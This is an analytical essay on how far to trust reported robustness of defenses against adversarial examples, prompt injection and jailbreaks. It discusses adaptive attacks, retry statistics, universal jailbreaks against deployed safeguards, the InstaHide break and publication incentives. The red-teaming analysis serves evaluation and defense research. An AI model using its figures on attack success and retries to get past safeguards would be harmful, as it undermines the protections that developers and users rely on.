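The best evidence is the test by Pintor and colleagues, in which the indicators flagged all seven flawed evaluations and neither of the two sound ones. But they chose six of the seven because earlier work had already shown that the evaluations were wrong. Carlini and colleagues similarly included each item in their checklist because it would have exposed several evaluations that had already failed. Both the test and the checklist therefore rely mostly on known failures, which are much easier to explain than new ones are to predict.

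The case of Deep Neural Rejection comes closest to a real prediction, because Pintor and colleagues included it as an example of a detector, not as a known failure. Its accuracy fell from 75% to 3% after they used the indicators to find and fix faults in the attack. However, one of the team, Angelo Sotgiu, had helped develop the defense, so they knew it unusually well. Neither group scored a batch of untested defenses first and then attacked all of them, as a proper trial would require.

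False alarms are a problem too. Pintor and colleagues examined six newer image classifiers, five of them from the RobustBench leaderboard. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten pictures for each classifier, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. But they did not show that any of the six was less robust than claimed. Later attacks have hardly improved on AutoAttack's results for the leading networks on RobustBench, so most of these alarms probably came from a fault in the attack that made little difference within the size limit.

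Nobody can yet say whether these warning signs separate good language model defenses from bad ones, because all twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed. Some builders had avoided the most obvious mistakes. For instance, Data Sentinel's builders had tested it against simple adaptive attacks and a gradient attack.

Several broken defenses would have passed at least a quick check. Ten of the thirteen papers that Tramèr and colleagues examined in 2020 included an adaptive attack, and all ten defenses failed anyway. Applying the checklist to TAR would have raised doubts about its builders' attacks, many of which were near-copies of one another, but neither list covers the fixed order of the training data. SEAM failed against an attack outside its threat model, which even flawless tests of its claim would have missed.

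Asymmetrical adversarial training is the clearest case these warning signs miss, because the fault was in the loss function of the defenders' own adaptive attack. An attack with no limit on how much it could change a picture would probably have succeeded despite the fault, since even a poor search can end up at a picture of something else. Readers could have found the fault only by comparing the loss function with the rule the defense uses to accept or reject a picture.

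## How far to discount a reported success rate

A defense can show no warning signs and still fail later, so a reader has to decide how far to discount its reported success rate. Ordinary statistics can account for how many attacks the testers ran and how many a real attacker would run. The reader also has to consider how often similar claims have failed when outsiders tested them.

### No successes in n attempts

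Suppose every attack has the same chance $p$ of success, independently of the others. The chance that $n$ attacks all fail is then $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as 3%, and after 1,000 failures it could be 0.3%. Establishing much lower rates takes too many attempts to be practical. According to Carlini's *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, a defense in systems security counts as broken if an attack works one time in $2^{20}$, or about a million, while in machine learning the attack has to work every time. Ruling out the systems security rate would take about three million failed attacks in a row.

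The $n$ in the formula must be the number of independent trials. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's safety tests, describes ten prompt-injection attempts in each of 129 browser scenarios. None succeeded when the product's strongest safeguards were on. Treating these as 1,290 independent attempts gives an upper bound of 0.23%. But if one attempt fails in a scenario, the other nine may well fail too, and counting only the 129 scenarios gives a bound of 2.3%.

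The bound also covers only attacks of the kind the testers sampled. Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.05% on the success rate, but Willison warns that these failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail. Such an attack could work every time, however many attempts of the original kind fail.

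### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

At 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some targets are easier than others. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of an agent's tasks can't be attacked at all, while each attempt on the other half has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a random task succeed only 43% of the time, and no number of attempts can raise that above 50%. Variation between targets always lowers the result in this way:

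$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^k.$$

Learning has the opposite effect. The contests run by Jain and colleagues suggest that an attacker who studies each failure may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first.

The formula can be checked against published results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, come from a Gray Swan test reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The others come from Anthropic's Opus 5 card and were measured without Anthropic's additional safeguards. The last column gives the number of independent attempts that would have produced the measured result.

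| Model and test | Success per attempt | Measured success after repeated attempts | Formula's prediction | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% | 21 |
| Opus 5, fixed set of injections | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same set | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% | 7 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 scenarios after 200 | nearly all | 12 |
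| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios after 200 | 27 of 40 | 70 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios after 200 | 9 of 14 | 14 |

The formula overestimated success in every case, so differences between targets mattered more than learning from earlier attempts in these tests. Early attempts still raise the success rate by almost as much as the formula predicts. Ten attempts against Opus 4.5 produced at least one success 33.6% of the time, close to the formula's 38%.

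An average success rate can hide a weakness in one scenario. In the computer-use test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, or roughly 0.5%. All of these were in the same scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. The 200 attempts in each of the other 13 scenarios all failed. The coding test may understate the danger to Opus 5, because the attacking program had practiced on earlier models.

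Different tests can also reverse a ranking. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests, hidden instructions succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Anthropic's card gives success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9% for the same models. Sol is the weakest of the three in OpenAI's tests and the strongest in Anthropic's. The number of attempts alone can't explain the reversal, so the attacks or the tasks must have differed in ways that affected the models unequally.

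Readers often can't make even this comparison. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that only one had published success rates by number of attempts.

### A percentage off or a chance of collapse

Past errors in self-reported figures have varied too much to subtract a standard percentage from every one. In Croce and Hein's AutoAttack tests of classifiers without randomness, most stayed within 10 points of their claimed accuracy, and most of the others lost more than 30 points.

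Suppose a builder claims 50% robust accuracy, and a reader thinks there is a 75% chance that the true figure is about 46% and a 25% chance that it is about 5%. The average is 36%, which is at least ten points wrong in either case. Giving both figures with their probabilities is a better forecast, especially for someone who would be ruined by the worse outcome.

A collapse does not always mean that every attack succeeds. Tramèr and colleagues found that most of their thirteen defenses added no robustness at all, and their attacks reduced accuracy to that of the baseline model. A reader therefore needs to know how the model does without the defense under an equally strong attack. If $r$ is the reported attack success rate, $u$ the rate for the undefended model and $q$ the chance of collapse, the average forecast is

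$$(1-q)\,r + q\,u.$$

The uncertainty is mostly about $q$, and past re-evaluations are the best available guide to it.

### Base rates for three kinds of defense

The batches below are more useful than a list of famous breaks because the testers reported the defenses that held up as well as those that failed.

| Kind of defense | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Image defenses from leading conferences | Hand-built attacks, 2018 and 2020 | 20 of 22 fell below their claims |
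| Wider sample of image classifiers | AutoAttack, 2020 | 13 of 49 lost more than 10 points |
| Language-model defenses | Adaptive attacks, 2025 | 12 of 12 fell below their claims |
| Deployed safeguards | Attacks by UK AISI up to December 2025 | Universal jailbreak in every system tested |
| Deployed safeguards | FAR.AI's fixed attacks, July 2026 | Universal jailbreak in 2 of 4 models |

For image defenses, the starting discount depends on how familiar the mechanism is. A defense with an unfamiliar mechanism is best compared with the group in which 20 of 22 failed, while a small variation on adversarial training is closer to the wider sample. A RobustBench score for an adversarially trained network needs hardly any discount, because later attacks have barely improved on AutoAttack for such networks.

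Nasr and colleagues chose twelve language-model defenses to cover many techniques, rather than at random, and all twelve failed. In a random sample, that result would suggest a true failure rate of at least 78%, at 95% confidence. But they left out CaMeL and two similar designs, and if those three had counted as successes, the result would have been 12 failures in 15. The base rate therefore applies to defenses that try to make a model resist or recognize an attack, and is weak evidence about designs that restrict what the model can do.

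On AgentDojo, they tested seven added defenses on four models, making 28 pairings. In 17 of these, the fixed attack succeeded no more than 6% of the time. In the same 17, the adaptive attack succeeded between 47% and 99% of the time, with a median of 75%. Part of the increase comes from repetition, because the adaptive attack had up to 800 queries per case and needed only one success.

Readers should expect a determined team working with the developer to find a universal jailbreak for deployed safeguards. UK AISI had studied more than 30 AI systems by December 2025, though it did not necessarily attack the safeguards of all of them. This record doesn't show how often robustness claims fail, because developers rarely claim that no jailbreak exists. The chance that a jailbreak exists is close to 100% on this record, so the difficulty of finding one is more useful for choosing between products.

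### Failed attacks that nobody publishes

Researchers publish successful attacks more readily than failed ones, which makes defenses look weaker as a group than they are. Let $b$ be the true share of defenses that attackers can break, $s$ the chance that they publish a break and $f$ the chance that they publish a failed attempt. The share of breaks among published results is

$$\frac{bs}{bs+(1-b)f}.$$

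If attackers can break half of all defenses, and they publish 90% of the breaks but only 10% of the failed attempts, then 90% of the published results will be breaks. These percentages are invented, since nobody has counted the unpublished failed attempts.

Selective reporting most affects breaks of single defenses, which makes them poor evidence of how often defenses fail. The bias is smaller when testers attack a batch of defenses and report every result, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2020. They also complained that earlier papers usually described only the final, successful attack, so readers can't tell how many ideas the attackers tried before one worked.

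There is also a bias in the other direction. Most defenses never get a serious independent test, and a defense that nobody has attacked can look as sound as one that experts failed to break. The absence of a published break is weak evidence of robustness unless someone is known to have tried to break the defense.

Selection also affects the fixed tests in system cards. The injection set in the Opus 5 card contains 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models, so it should be harder than a random sample of attacks. The set builds on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Anthropic warns that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others because participants had attacked that model when creating the set. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the competition paper, as did staff of the British and American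 government institutes. Outside involvement makes the test more credible than a purely internal one, but it ranks models from three companies that helped to produce the underlying research.

### A 2% claim worked through

Suppose a company reports that 20 of 1,000 prompt injections succeeded against its email agent, a rate of 2%. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3% to 3.1%. The more important questions are how many tries an attacker gets, whether the testers adapted their attacks, and who the testers were.

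With ten tries, the retry formula gives 18%, and adjusting for the pattern in the Opus 4.5 test lowers this to 16%. With 100 tries, the formula gives 87%. But in the Opus 4.5 test, 100 tries had the same effect as about 21 independent ones, which would lower the figure to about 35%.

If the company used a fixed list, the 17 AgentDojo pairings are the closest comparison. If it used its own adaptive attack, the right estimate is less clear. Ten of the thirteen image defenses from 2020 had passed their builders' adaptive attacks before outsiders broke them, so the chance of collapse could easily be one half or more. No study has separated the effect of the tester's independence from the effect of a better attack, so the even odds in the table are a judgment.

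| How the company got its 2% | What the attacker can do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' adaptive attack | One try | 1% to 3% |
| Outsiders' adaptive attack | Ten tries | About 16% |
| Outsiders' adaptive attack | 100 tries | About 35%; 87% if tries are independent |
| Company's own adaptive attack | 100 tries, with feedback | Even odds of about 35% or about 75% |
| Company's own test with a fixed list | Hundreds of tries, with feedback | 47% to 99% |

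The first three rows assume that the outsiders were skilled and had enough time. The last two assume that the attacker can see how the agent responds, which someone emailing a stranger usually can't. Anthropic calls its threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers don't know the exact task in advance and risk detection with every attempt. An operator who can limit retries and hide the agent's responses therefore has good reason to use a lower estimate.

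Anthropic made a real claim of about this size for its Claude browser extension. In a post on prompt-injection defenses, it reported a 2.0% attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4 with improved safeguards. The test was adaptive but internal, so it is closest to the fourth row. The attacking program had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as a share of the attacks each model encountered, so it is not the chance that an attacker with 100 attempts eventually succeeds.

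A later Anthropic browser test gives some idea of how much more often tougher attacks can succeed. In the first test, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. In the later one, which used attacks by professional red-teamers, 31.5% succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 without safeguards. With the strongest safeguards on, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, though no independent team has confirmed that result yet.

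### Hours and dollars to a first break

Jailbreaks with similar success rates can take very different amounts of effort to find. Of two such jailbreaks that UK AISI compared, one took ten minutes to find and the other more than seven hours. UK AISI also found that jailbreaking took about 20 minutes for an open-weight model and five hours for a well-defended closed one.

The cost of a successful attack is more useful to an operator than the success rate, because the operator can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. Cost also suits safeguards meant to delay misuse. UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can give society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. A success rate measured after unlimited effort would not reflect that benefit.

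But break times measured on a few attempts are very imprecise. If the time to a break varies at random, as in the calculation for unclaimed prizes, a single result of seven hours is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. If two models were equally strong, the later one would still take at least 42 times as long to break in about one comparison in 43. The difference UK AISI found is therefore probably real, but "40 times" is a rough estimate of its size.

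The unit used to measure an attacker's effort also matters. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing people and programs by number of attempts, because a program may make thousands in the time it takes a person to write a few. The hours an attack takes depend on the tester's skill, and a dollar figure may omit the months spent developing a tool. The effort required also falls sharply once someone publishes a working attack, so an estimate needs to give its date and say which attacks were already public.

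Tests that fail to break the defense belong in the results too. If one team succeeds after three hours and another gives up after forty, reporting an average of three hours makes the defense look much weaker than it is. The second result should appear as "more than forty hours".

A graph of success rate against money or time spent would combine the two measures. Its height at $100 would give the success rate for an attacker with that budget, and the amount spent where it reaches 50% would give a typical cost. A second line for the same model without the defense would show how much of that cost the defense added.

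## Publication incentives and the culture of breaking defenses

Readers could trust published robustness figures more if conferences caught weak evaluations before accepting papers. Nicholas Carlini, who has co-written much of the work re-evaluating image classifier defenses, argues that the way researchers earn credit makes this unlikely. Researchers gain little by breaking their own defenses, and others who break them later may struggle to publish the result.

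### Why weak evaluations pass review

In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) partly blamed a shortage of expert reviewers for flawed defenses passing peer review. He wrote the essay after he and three colleagues had broken thirteen peer-reviewed defenses. Each of the three leading machine-learning conferences was then receiving 50 to 100 papers proposing such defenses. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of the available reviewers can recognize a weak attack and each paper gets three reviewers. One paper in eight, or ten out of 80, would then have no reviewer who can do so.

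The workload has grown since then. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports that NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions on all subjects that year, up about tenfold in less than a decade. Reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks. In the experience of Schaeffer's group, finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters takes much longer.

Builders have little reason to look for flaws in their own defenses. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences seldom accept. Carlini doesn't think builders test badly on purpose, but weak tests can dominate the literature even if nobody cheats. If 100 teams each build an unsound defense and half of them test it hard, those 50 find the flaw and have nothing to submit. The other 50 test lightly and submit their papers. Reviewers then see only papers with weak evaluations,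 although half the teams were careful.

Carlini also says that reviewers reject defenses with modest claims, so researchers can only get one accepted by claiming that it works under every threat model. This is an exaggeration, since all thirteen papers in the 2020 batch limited how much an attacker could change the input. But they all claimed white-box robustness, the hardest kind to achieve, which fits a milder version of his complaint.

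### Carlini's claims and the record

Some other details in the essay are less precise than the research behind it. Carlini writes that three of the thirteen papers had no adaptive attack, and a few lines later that all of them tried one. The paper by Tramèr and colleagues, which he co-wrote, supports the first statement. He also writes that the defenses failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, often by making gradients hard to follow. This is true of some of them, but not of asymmetrical adversarial training, which failed because its builders had chosen the wrong loss function for their attack.

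In the summary of a 2019 talk, Carlini wrote that researchers had proposed several hundred defenses and that attackers had quickly broken most of them. He may be right, but there seems to be no published count. The three large re-evaluations that used hand-built attacks cover 32 defenses in total. When Croce and Hein tested models with AutoAttack in 2020, most had robust accuracy within 10 percentage points of what their builders had reported.

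Carlini's 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, was gloomier. In the slides, he contrasts the rapid improvement of image generators since 2014 with a lack of visible progress on adversarial examples since 2013. He also compares the field with cryptography, whose AES cipher he calls "basically perfect", and complains that researchers keep publishing defenses that are "broken by undergrads". He names no such undergraduates in the slides, and experienced researchers carried out the best-known breaks.

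The contrast with image generators also leaves out some progress. The best networks on RobustBench resist attack much better than the one Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. Carlini does credit the field with learning to test defenses properly and with proving some robustness on ImageNet. "Crisis" is a fair word for the steady supply of new defenses that fail, but it is too strong for the field as a whole.

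### The work and rewards of breaking a defense

Breaking a defense can take only a few hours. Carlini (2020), in *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples*, recorded a white-box gradient attack on a detector that was about to appear at a leading security conference. He measured the detector by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Carlini spent the first 44 minutes setting up and the next 15 confirming the builders' result. Using only standard techniques, he had reduced the AUC to 0.40 after 72 minutes and to 0.017 after less than two and a half hours.

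Few people, however, have as much practice as Carlini, who says in *Why I attack* (2024) that he has co-written more attacks on defenses against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. Even for him, a publishable re-evaluation takes longer than the attack itself. The 2020 re-evaluation of thirteen defenses took four researchers two months, or more than four days per defense.

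The attackers then have to persuade reviewers that the work is new. In the public reviews of the 2020 paper, one reviewer listed as a weakness that existing techniques had broken the defenses. Yet this was one of the paper's main findings, because it meant the builders could have found the flaws with tools they already had. The same reviewer suggested that the main text cover only a few interesting defenses. That would have made the paper easier to read, but if papers routinely reported only interesting breaks, readers couldn't work out how often defenses fail. Another reviewer, a security specialist, thought the paper important because it exposed the low quality of defenses that conferences were accepting. The meta-review recommended acceptance after several rounds of discussion.

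The complaint about novelty has some merit. In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini himself said that breaking a defense is useful but teaching a lesson is better. Another break by a familiar method teaches researchers little about attacks. But anyone considering that defense still needs to know it is broken, and a conference that rewards only novelty gives researchers no reason to check.

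Attackers also depend on builders' willingness to share code. Carlini and Wagner could not get code for seven of the ten detectors they attacked in 2017. By 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could get it for all thirteen defenses they studied, either publicly or on request. The builders of the detector in Carlini's recording gave him their code before they had finished releasing it, which helped him defeat the detector in an afternoon.

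One of those builders was Ben Zhao, a professor at the University of Chicago, whose relationship with Carlini later soured. Carlini co-wrote the 2024 paper that defeated Glaze, the tool from Zhao's group that alters artists' pictures to protect their style. By Carlini's account, Zhao then said on a public chat server with 15,000 members that Carlini didn't care about improving security. Carlini replied that he attacks defenses mainly because he enjoys puzzles, but also because people can't fix a flaw they don't know about.

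The dispute was partly about when to publish. Carlini delays publication when a system's operator can repair the flaw, and he once gave OpenAI 90 days to fix one in ChatGPT. With Glaze, he saw no reason to wait, because a repair could not protect pictures already posted and each day of delay would lead more artists to rely on the tool. He sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors.

### The dispute over InstaHide's prize

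A better-documented quarrel concerns InstaHide, a method from Princeton University for training a model on private pictures without revealing them. It is a privacy method, so the attacker's aim is to recover the pictures, not to fool a classifier. InstaHide mixes a private picture with several others and then flips the signs of the pixel values at random:

$$\tilde{x} = \sigma \circ (\lambda_1 x_1 + \lambda_2 x_2 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k).$$

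Here $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the pictures, with pixel values from −1 to 1, the $\lambda$s are random mixing weights, and $\sigma$ is a list of random signs, one for each pixel value. The result looks like noise. But Carlini (2020) pointed out in *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* that the random signs hide only the sign of each value. Anyone can remove them by taking absolute values, which makes a cat recognizable again in his example.

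The abstract of *InstaHide* calls the method a "simple encryption of training images". Carlini's main objection was that the paper never said what an attacker should be unable to learn, so no experiment could prove the paper wrong. Four months after first presenting the work, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) set a clear test in *InstaHide Challenge*, releasing 5,000 encoded images made from 100 private ones and inviting people to recover the originals.

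Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *An Attack on InstaHide*, soon broke the InstaHide challenge. They had the encoded pictures, their labels and the mixing weights of the private pictures, but not the random signs. One attack grouped the encodings that shared a private picture and then solved for that picture. It took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, or less than $20 in rental fees. Its best version scored 0.90 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The other attack exploited a predictable random number generator in the challenge's code, cost about $4 and scored 0.98.

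About a month later, InstaHide won second place and $50,000 in the Bell Labs Prize, which drew 208 proposals (Schultz, 2020, *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*). Carlini called the award "a grave error". He also accused the builders of changing their claim after the attack, because the senior researcher, Sanjeev Arora, had written that they never intended InstaHide as mission-critical encryption.

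InstaHide's builders saw security as a matter of degree. One of them, Zhao Song, told Schultz that the right question is how quickly someone can break a system and what happens then. Arora called InstaHide a "first-cut solution" that others should test. The builders also argued that the attack needs many encodings of the same picture and would fail if users released only one encoding of each.

Carlini corrected parts of his essay within two days. He had complained that the builders kept their entry in the competition and had not accepted his solution on the challenge's leaderboard. He then added that the solution was now on the leaderboard and that the builders had told the prize committee about the attack, which means the committee knew about it when it made the award.

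Carlini was clearly right about the challenge, and a cost of $20 is a good answer to the builders' argument that the attack was too expensive to be practical. His claim that InstaHide is not private under any definition he could state is harder to assess, and he admits it might satisfy some other definition. The builders' narrower claims may be true, but they made them only after the attack, so nobody could have tested them when the paper came out.

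### What happens after a break

Sometimes other researchers repair the defense. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that randomly altering the pictures before encoding them easily stopped Carlini's attack. They then broke the repaired version too. Even if a repair stops the published attack, it creates a new defense that needs its own test.

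A paper usually stays unchanged after its defense is broken. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove flawed papers and no process for attaching corrections. Authors can withdraw an accepted paper, but by custom they rarely do, even when they admit a mistake. Nearly all the teams whose defenses failed in 2020 acknowledged the attacks, but later readers of a paper would not see a private acknowledgment.

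There appears to be no study of how often researchers keep citing a defense as sound after someone has broken it. Schaeffer and colleagues report a related figure: a critique of a famous 2019 paper about adversarial examples has only 2% as many citations as the paper itself. This is only one pair of papers, and the 2019 paper did not propose a defense. Citation counts also don't show whether people cite a defense because they trust it or because it failed.

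Researchers may not use a correction even when it is easy to find. Bunzel, for example, ranked MeanSparse by its AutoAttack score, although RobustBench lists the lower, corrected figure beside it.

### Proposed reforms

Tramèr and colleagues want people who build defenses to concentrate on adaptive attacks and move the results of other tests to an appendix. But a conference rule requiring an adaptive attack in every defense paper would do little unless reviewers could judge the attack's quality. Ten of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied already came with an adaptive attack and failed anyway. A rule that named particular attacks would be worse, because someone can always build a weak defense that stops a given attack.

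A requirement to release code is easier to enforce. Releasing code shortens the time before someone exposes a bad evaluation, though it doesn't prevent one. InstaHide's designers released their code along with a challenge, and Carlini's group solved it the following week.

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences open a separate track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge a critique by its rigor and importance instead of its novelty, the criticized authors could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The proposal appeared at NeurIPS 2025, but no major conference appears to have adopted it yet. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is largely anecdotal, and several of them have written refutations that such a track would reward.

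The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* already invites reproducibility studies, although one researcher reported having to push back hard against indifferent reviewers there. NeurIPS (2026) chose 64 of the journal's papers to be presented at its conference this year, which could give reproducibility studies a larger audience if any were chosen.

Refutations can also be wrong. The researchers who attacked "Ensemble everything everywhere" later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. Carlini said in his 2019 talk that errors are acceptable when testing a defense but not when testing an attack. This is too lenient about defenses, since people may rely on them, but a false break can discredit sound work. Letting a defense's developers check the attack before publication, as Tramèr and colleagues did, is an easy precaution.

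A bounty on a published paper would give outsiders a reason to attack it early. The InstaHide challenge was similar, but it seems to have offered a place on a leaderboard and no money. The challenge turned a vague claim into a testable one. Its weakness was that InstaHide's builders ran it. Carlini's group sent them working code on November 10, 2020, but the result did not appear on the leaderboard until December 6. A conference or another independent host would have less reason to delay.

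### Whether harsh criticism discourages new ideas

Tougher standards could also drive away ideas that need time to develop. Kai Li, another of InstaHide's builders, told Schultz that a new approach takes a while to become a practical technology. The history of adversarial training supports him, since early versions failed before Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into one of the few defenses to survive re-evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues say some of the techniques they defeated may still have merit in another form.

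Public criticism can be especially hard on junior researchers. Carlini praised InstaHide's first author, a doctoral student, for careful experiments and clear code, but in the same essay he called the project fundamentally misguided. But Schaeffer and colleagues point out that junior researchers also suffer when flawed work goes unchallenged, because they waste time building on it and may blame themselves when they can't reproduce it. Nobody seems to have measured whether breaks drive people out of the field. With 50 to 100 submissions per conference in 2020, there was no obvious shortage of new defenses, though some researchers may still have given up.

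Reviewers could protect early ideas without accepting inflated figures. Researchers can present a promising mechanism, claim robustness only against a narrow class of attackers and name the attacks nobody has tried. Dhouib and colleagues did roughly this in 2026 when they claimed robustness only against static attacks. In 2020, Carlini complained that good papers with such restricted claims were never accepted, and said he would rather see modest work done well than "groundbreaking" results that are clearly wrong.

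## Whether outside testing is academia's most valuable contribution

University researchers have exposed many false robustness claims, but they are no longer the only outsiders doing this work. Company employees ran most of the largest study of language-model defenses, and government testers can examine parts of commercial safeguards that academics never see. Academics have also produced training methods and benchmarks, which may have helped more than breaking another defense would have.

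### The case for academic testers

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compare academics with "white-hat" hackers, who break into systems so the owners can fix them. Companies that sell models have to balance robustness against usefulness, and security startups may be selling defenses of their own. Schwinn and colleagues argue that academics face no such constraints. They also think universities have too little computing power to lead in large-scale safety training and should concentrate on basic ideas and reliable results.

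Researchers can often break a defense on a small budget. In his 2020 recording, Carlini defeated the detector in under two and a half hours, and the attack on InstaHide cost less than $20. Schwinn and colleagues write that adaptive attacks have beaten over 50 defenses published at leading machine-learning conferences. That number is hard to confirm, since two of the three papers they cite covered only 22 defenses between them, two of which held up.

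Academics can face some of the same constraints as companies, because many build defenses themselves. InstaHide came from Princeton, and its designers defended it much as a company might have. Criticizing colleagues can also be awkward. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a critique of research methods in language-model security, reports mistakes only in aggregate, to spare researchers' reputations, and invites the criticized authors to get in touch privately. This is considerate, but someone choosing a defense can't tell which results to distrust. By contrast, Tramèr and colleagues named all thirteen defenses they attacked in 2020.

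### Who ran the twelve-defense study

In 2020, three of the four people who attacked those thirteen defenses worked at universities (Stanford, Tübingen and MIT), and the fourth was at Google. The fourteen authors of *The Attacker Moves Second* had very different employers:

| Employer | Authors |
|---|---|
| Google, including Google DeepMind | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 |
| Anthropic | 1 |
| Smaller companies | 3 |
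| Universities (ETH Zurich and Northeastern) | 2 |

People at companies did an even larger share of the work. According to the paper's list of contributions, Milad Nasr of OpenAI, Carlini of Anthropic and Chawin Sitawarin of Google DeepMind each ran one of the automated attacks, and two people from a smaller company organized the human contest. Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich helped propose the contest and write the first draft, but Nasr and colleagues credit nobody at a university with running an attack.

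These researchers change employers, so an affiliation shows only where someone worked at one time. By June 2026, a workshop program from the Stanford Security Lab (2026) listed Nasr at Anthropic. Javier Rando was at ETH Zurich when he wrote about the field's problems in 2025, and he had also joined Anthropic by the time the paper reached a major conference in 2026. Universities may therefore deserve some credit for work that their former researchers do elsewhere.

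When rivals test one another's methods, each has a reason to look hard for flaws. One company on a joint team would also find it difficult to slant the results, since the others would probably object. The choice of targets still matters, though. The twelve defenses included a Google product and several from other companies and universities, but no safeguard that OpenAI or Anthropic had built for its own products.

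Employers can also block a study's publication. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting of publications, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said the company had held back work showing weaknesses in its own models or in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that the aim was sometimes to avoid seeming hostile to competitors. DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research. Any such policy evidently had exceptions, because six months later Google employees co-wrote the study that broke Google's own Model Armor.

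The main danger is that company researchers won't test some targets, or will find a flaw and never publish it. Academics are most useful in those cases because their findings wouldn't embarrass their employer.

### Better access for government testers

Academics can rarely get much internal access to a commercial product. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025, the two teams met about once a week from May to August, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) also mentions more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing in three other campaigns. That is about two and a half years of full-time work for one person, far more than a doctoral student could spare.

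The UK government's AI Security Institute says it tests safeguards to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. Neither purpose requires it to tell the public which product is weak, and its best-known comparison doesn't name the models. An academic who breaks a product can name it, though the company's terms of use may restrict this and the company needs time to fix the problem first.

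In early 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that outsiders would seldom re-evaluate language-model defenses, because the models are expensive to run and the available attacks were inefficient. Cost has been less of an obstacle than they expected. Several groups have since re-evaluated defenses on small open models, and the median successful search by Nasr and colleagues took no more than 110 queries. But Schwinn and colleagues were partly right about who could do this work, since the broadest study relied heavily on company staff.

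### The argument that the problems are getting harder

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr, 2025) questions whether attacks on language models are teaching researchers much. Carlini and Tramèr have broken more defenses than almost anyone, so this criticism comes from inside the field.

They argue that the problems have become harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a slightly altered picture of a cat gets the label "dog", whereas a jailbreak succeeds if the answer is harmful. "Harmful" has no formal definition, and people without expertise can't easily judge whether instructions for a bomb would work. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker may do. If every prompt counts as an attack, asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has just supplied counts too, although it reveals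 no new weakness. Some threat models let the attacker retrain the model, which would have made no sense for classifiers because anyone can retrain a classifier to give wrong answers.

It is similarly difficult to find out whether a company trained a model on a particular book. Researchers look for signs of the book in the model's outputs, but a model could learn much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and fan discussions. With a small classifier, researchers could settle the question by training another copy without the disputed item, but doing this for a large language model could cost millions of dollars.

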